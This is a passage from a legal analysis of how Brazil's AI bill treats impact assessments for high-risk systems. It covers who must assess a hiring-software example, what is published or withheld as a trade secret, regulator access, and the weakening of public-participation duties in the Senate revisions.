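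The software firm is the developer and must complete its assessment before it first offers the product. The assessment might examine whether the scores disadvantage women or older people, what employers and applicants gain from faster screening, how the firm has corrected any bias, and whether the correction works. The firm must then share the assessment with the sectoral authority. Recruitment for supermarkets has no obvious regulator, so that authority would probably be the ANPD, unless the government gives the role to another body.

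The chain is the deployer, so on the broader reading of Article 25, it should carry out its own assessment before its recruiters start using the scores. The assessment would focus on the chain's own decisions, such as the minimum score for an interview, which jobs it uses the tool for, and whether a recruiter looks at rejected applications. The chain can ask the software firm for information, and if it also needs a data-protection report on the CVs, it can do both together.

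Read literally, the text does not require the chain to carry out an impact assessment, because the chain has not put the software on the market. The chain would still have to check the results for discrimination under Article 18. The text does not specify whether the two companies could share one assessment. Its reference to each party's role suggests that they could divide the work, but a general assessment by the software firm might not satisfy the requirement to consider the specific context.

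Suppose the chain notices after six months that the software gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers. It must immediately inform the sectoral authority and the software firm. It must notify the applicants only "when necessary", which the article doesn't define. If the software firm then changes the scoring model significantly, it must update its assessment.

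The chain could also become a developer under Article 18 by changing the system's purpose, for example by using the scores to choose which employees to dismiss. The same would happen if it made a "substantial modification", which the bill does not define. Retraining the software on the chain's own hiring records might qualify, and the chain would then have to carry out a developer's assessment for a product it had bought ready-made.

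## Who sees the results, and do affected people take part?

Under the Senate text, anyone may read the conclusions of an impact assessment, apart from trade secrets. Developers must send the full assessment to a regulator. People affected by a system take part only where the authorities require it. Gomes barely changed the publication rule in his revisions, but in November he replaced a general duty to involve affected people with a power for regulators to require it.

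### What the public can read

Article 29 of the July text makes the conclusions public, subject to industrial and trade secrets and to later regulation. Gomes kept the sentence in November as Article 28, and the National Congress text that the Senate approved has the same rule, also as Article 28.

The 2023 bill also listed what the published conclusions had to contain:

- the system's purpose, its context of use, and where and for how long it would operate
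- the measures against risk, and the risk remaining after them
- any participation by affected groups

Gomes's texts have no such list. The maker of a hiring filter could publish a single paragraph stating that it had found some risks and dealt with them. The competent authority can prevent this, because it works with the other SIA bodies to issue binding rules on what regulated parties publish about their use of AI. In November Gomes made those rules subject to trade secrets too.

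No version specifies who decides what counts as a secret, so the company will usually decide first. The filter's source code is a plausible secret. A finding that the filter gives lower scores to applicants over fifty is much less plausible as one, though a company might argue that detailed test results reveal how its product works.

Gomes wrote in his July opinion that publicity would have to be weighed against intellectual property and trade secrets, which suggests that a serious risk to rights could sometimes justify disclosure. The article reads more like a plain exception for protected information. In the same opinion, he accepted two amendments that added commercial and industrial secrecy to the foundations of the law, which gives companies another argument for withholding material.

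The article also sets no deadline for publication. It does not require a company to publish new conclusions each time it updates the assessment, so the public version could describe a system that the company has since retrained.

### What the regulator receives

A regulator should get much more than the public does. A paragraph of Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share the assessment itself and makes no exception for trade secrets, unlike the Article 12 rule on access to preliminary assessments. A developer that keeps its test results from the public would therefore have a weaker case for keeping them from the regulator.

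This duty was less controversial than openness to the public. Even Mecias de Jesus's Amendment 171 kept it for the impact assessment.

The Senate text names only the sectoral authority as a recipient of the assessment. The ANPD must run the public database, but in a sector with its own regulator, Article 25 gives it no automatic right to a developer's full assessment. It would have to get the assessment through cooperation within the SIA.

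Deployers have no express duty to share their assessments with anyone. The sharing duty in the 2023 bill was not limited to suppliers. If the supermarket chain has to make its own assessment of its hiring software, it must publish the conclusions under Article 28, but it need not send the full document to a regulator. A regulator could ask for the document by relying on Article 16, which gives sectoral authorities the task of receiving and analysing impact assessments and does not limit this to developers' assessments.

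### Public bodies and the database

Public bodies must also publish their preliminary assessments of high-risk systems, preferably on their own websites. The rule covers federal, state and municipal government, the administrative work of Congress and the courts, and private companies that run public services. It has no exception for trade secrets, so a city could not easily refuse to publish its classification of a school admissions system because the supplier objected.

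The 2023 bill required public bodies to publish these assessments whatever the level of risk. Gomes's narrower rule leaves out cases where outside scrutiny would be most useful. If a welfare office wrongly decides that its software is not high-risk, it has nothing to publish, and nobody outside can check its reasoning. The office may not have written its reasoning down, since the preliminary assessment became optional in November.

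The competent authority must work with the sectoral authorities to create a public database containing the public documents from impact assessments of high-risk systems. Sectoral regulators may keep their own databases if the formats are compatible. The public database would save people from searching every company's website, but it would not give them more information about a system than the company already had to publish.

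It also helps only people who know what to look for. An applicant rejected by the supermarket has a right to know that AI was involved, but the article on that right does not expressly include the product's name. Without it, they may not find the right entry.

Neither of the two amendments on this part of the text changed it. Senator Alessandro Vieira's Amendment 134 concerned the database and the information public bodies must give about high-risk systems. Gomes rejected it in November as too prescriptive and said the text already dealt with its proposals. According to the minutes published by Senado Federal, he listed it as partly accepted on 5 December, citing the sectoral authorities' help in creating the database, the reference to relevant legislation, and the permission for sectoral databases. But all three were already in the July text, which he had presented before Vieira's amendment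 came up for analysis.

Senator Mara Gabrilli's Amendment 146 would have let the health regulator decide whether to publish assessment documents for health AI widely or show them only to health professionals and services. Gomes said he had accepted part of the amendment to improve the sectoral authorities' role in registering systems. But the article on the database has the same wording in November as in July, and it doesn't include the restriction. Gabrilli's idea has some merit, because patients can misread figures on diagnostic accuracy, but the assessment is supposed to protect their rights, and giving them a plain summary would be better than withholding the documents.

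### When companies must consult affected people

Under Article 26 of the July text, the preparation of an impact assessment *incluirá* (shall include) public participation by the different social groups affected, especially vulnerable ones, according to the risk and the organisation's economic size. The authorities could waive this requirement or allow a simplified form.

Gomes removed that article in November. In its place, a new paragraph in Article 25 lets the competent and sectoral authorities decide when participation is necessary and when a simplified form is enough. They must also indicate the criteria for it. The Senate kept this paragraph.

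The two versions differ most if the authorities do nothing. Under the July text, participation would still have been the rule, though a company might have complained that it needed regulations to know how to organise it. Under the later texts, no company has to consult anyone until an authority tells it to. The later texts also no longer mention vulnerable groups, risk or company size in this provision, so the authorities are free to choose other criteria.

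The July text was stricter than the 2023 bill on participation in the first assessment, which the 2023 bill had left for the authority to regulate. In November Gomes returned to roughly the 2023 position. But the 2023 bill had also required companies to consult interested parties, at least in a simplified way, whenever they updated an assessment. It had also required public bodies to hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system, with information about the data, the system's general logic and the test results. The Senate text includes neither duty.

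Given the supermarket chain's size and the kind of decision involved, the July rule would probably have required it to talk to trade unions, organisations of disabled people or groups of older jobseekers about its hiring software. These groups might have pointed out that gaps in a CV often reflect childcare or illness. Under the Senate text, the chain can decide whether to ask them.

Even in July, Gomes left much to regulation. The article did not specify how to choose participants, who could represent applicants not yet known to the company, or whether the company had to answer objections. A company could have held one poorly attended meeting and claimed to comply. Regulators would have had to set a standard, as they will if they use their powers under the Senate text.

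Some support for participation remains elsewhere in the bill. Article 3 lists transparent and participatory governance among the law's principles, and Article 40 encourages companies to set up governance programmes that let affected people take part. Article 40 still gives the section on impact assessments as an example, although Gomes has since deleted the general duty from that section. A regulator that wanted to require consultations could cite both articles in its reasons.

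Affected people can also take part when regulators add a new use to the high-risk list, because Article 16 requires "social participation" in that procedure. The Senate text adds an express right for the affected business sectors to comment, but people affected by a particular system have no equivalent right when its developer assesses it.

Affected people may also find it harder to know whom to contact. The July text defined an *encarregado*, a person or committee that would serve as a company's channel of communication with them and the authorities. Gomes deleted the definition in November, saying he did not want to make companies' internal structures rigid. The loss is modest, because the July articles on the impact assessment had given the *encarregado* no task and a company can still appoint one.

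### Participation "a posteriori"

In the summary of changes that accompanied the November text, Gomes wrote that the public would participate *a posteriori*, or afterwards. None of the four articles on the impact assessment includes this rule. Article 25 leaves it to the authorities to decide when participation is necessary and does not limit it to any stage.

Gomes may have meant that people would comment on a finished assessment, or on a system already in use. Either would fit his wider preference for regulation after the fact. The text requires companies to complete the assessment before a system enters the market, so by the time people commented, the developer would have settled the design and perhaps signed contracts. Affected people could still influence a later update, but they would have to persuade the company to change a product it was already selling.

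A regulator could lawfully require an earlier consultation. A company might object, citing Gomes's summary as evidence of what he intended, but the articles the Senate approved do not rule out an earlier consultation.

### Warnings about unexpected risks

In the same revision, Gomes replaced the duty to warn affected people immediately of an unexpected risk with a duty to notify them "when necessary".

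The newer wording leaves open who judges the necessity and who sends the notice. A supermarket that discovers a bias in its hiring software might wait for the software firm to act, while the firm waits for the regulator. Applicants who don't know that anything went wrong may then miss the chance to use their right under the bill to contest their results.

There are reasons for some flexibility in notifying affected people. A company may be unable to identify all of them, and a warning sent before it understands the fault could alarm people or lead them to seek the wrong remedy. Gomes could have addressed these problems by allowing a short delay or a public notice. Companies must still notify the regulator immediately, so when affected people find out will depend largely on how quickly the regulator decides they need to know.

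### Amendments 63, 65, 66, 87 and 120

Gomes defended public scrutiny when he rejected these five amendments in July, but he changed his position before the committee voted. In July he answered them and three others in a single passage, where he named three subjects: public participation in preparing the assessment, its publication, and the hiring of outside consultants. He did not say which amendments concerned which subject.

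His reason was that risk-based regulation is compatible with a rights-based approach only if it comes with "algum grau de escrutínio público" (some degree of public scrutiny) and effective minimum guarantees. The reply makes sense only if at least some of the amendments would have reduced that scrutiny.

He had little left to defend on outside consultants, because the July articles on the assessment had already dropped the 2023 bill's rule on outside assessors. The nearest equivalent was the competent authority's separate power to order an external, independent audit of a high-risk system.

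The November text had already dropped compulsory participation, which gives some support to his later explanation that listing the five as partly accepted only corrected the record. It also suggests which "excessive requirements" he had in mind. He gave way on participation but kept the publication of conclusions, which would explain why the acceptance was only partial. He could also say that he had kept his word, since published conclusions and a public database do amount to "some degree" of scrutiny. That reply would not cover the people affected by a system. He had defended their part in the assessment in July, then made it dependent on a regulator without explaining why his July argument no longer applied to them.

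Political pressure may be part of the explanation. Brasil de Fato reported that an earlier attempt to vote on Gomes's report failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the industry confederation CNI, and resistance from the right and far right. The article is about the bill as a whole, so it does not show that anyone made participation a condition of support.

### Is compulsory participation worth the cost?

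A small developer might have to find representatives of several affected groups, explain a technical product to them and record their views before earning anything from it. If the developer retrains the software every few weeks, repeated consultations could delay corrections as well as new features. It may also have to reveal an unreleased product to outsiders. These are fair objections to a full consultation for every assessment, and they fit the economic-freedom argument Gomes made on 5 December.

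These objections are weaker against the July text, which adjusted participation to the company's risk and size and let authorities simplify or waive it. Confidentiality agreements can protect a product before launch, and a company can ask people about a decision that affects them without showing them its code. It may also learn about harms its own tests would miss. For example, a developer can measure whether its software scores two groups differently only if it knows which groups to compare.

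Civil-society organisations were already commenting on Gomes's drafts before July. On 8 May, the consumer association Idec (2024) sent him a submission on his preliminary text. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) sent a joint submission the next day with a campaign against facial recognition, two criminal justice organisations and a research group at the federal public defenders' school, among others. Their work concerns people who often cannot avoid a high-risk system, such as suspects, who cannot choose which software the police use. A consultation before the system is introduced may be their only chance to influence it.

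ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) called for citizens and businesses to participate broadly in deciding how Brazil should regulate AI. ITS Rio, a technology and society institute in Rio de Janeiro, finished the note two weeks after Gomes presented the preliminary text, and said the short deadline for comments on the bill itself had limited it to a few issues. In July, however, Gomes counted twelve hearings and called the Senate's debate one of its most participatory in recent years.

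The argument continued after the bill reached the Chamber. In October 2025, the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) published proposals for improving the bill's wording, with a full chapter on impact assessments. To make participation the general rule again, the deputies could restore Article 26 of the July text, which already lets regulators exempt companies for which a consultation would be disproportionate.
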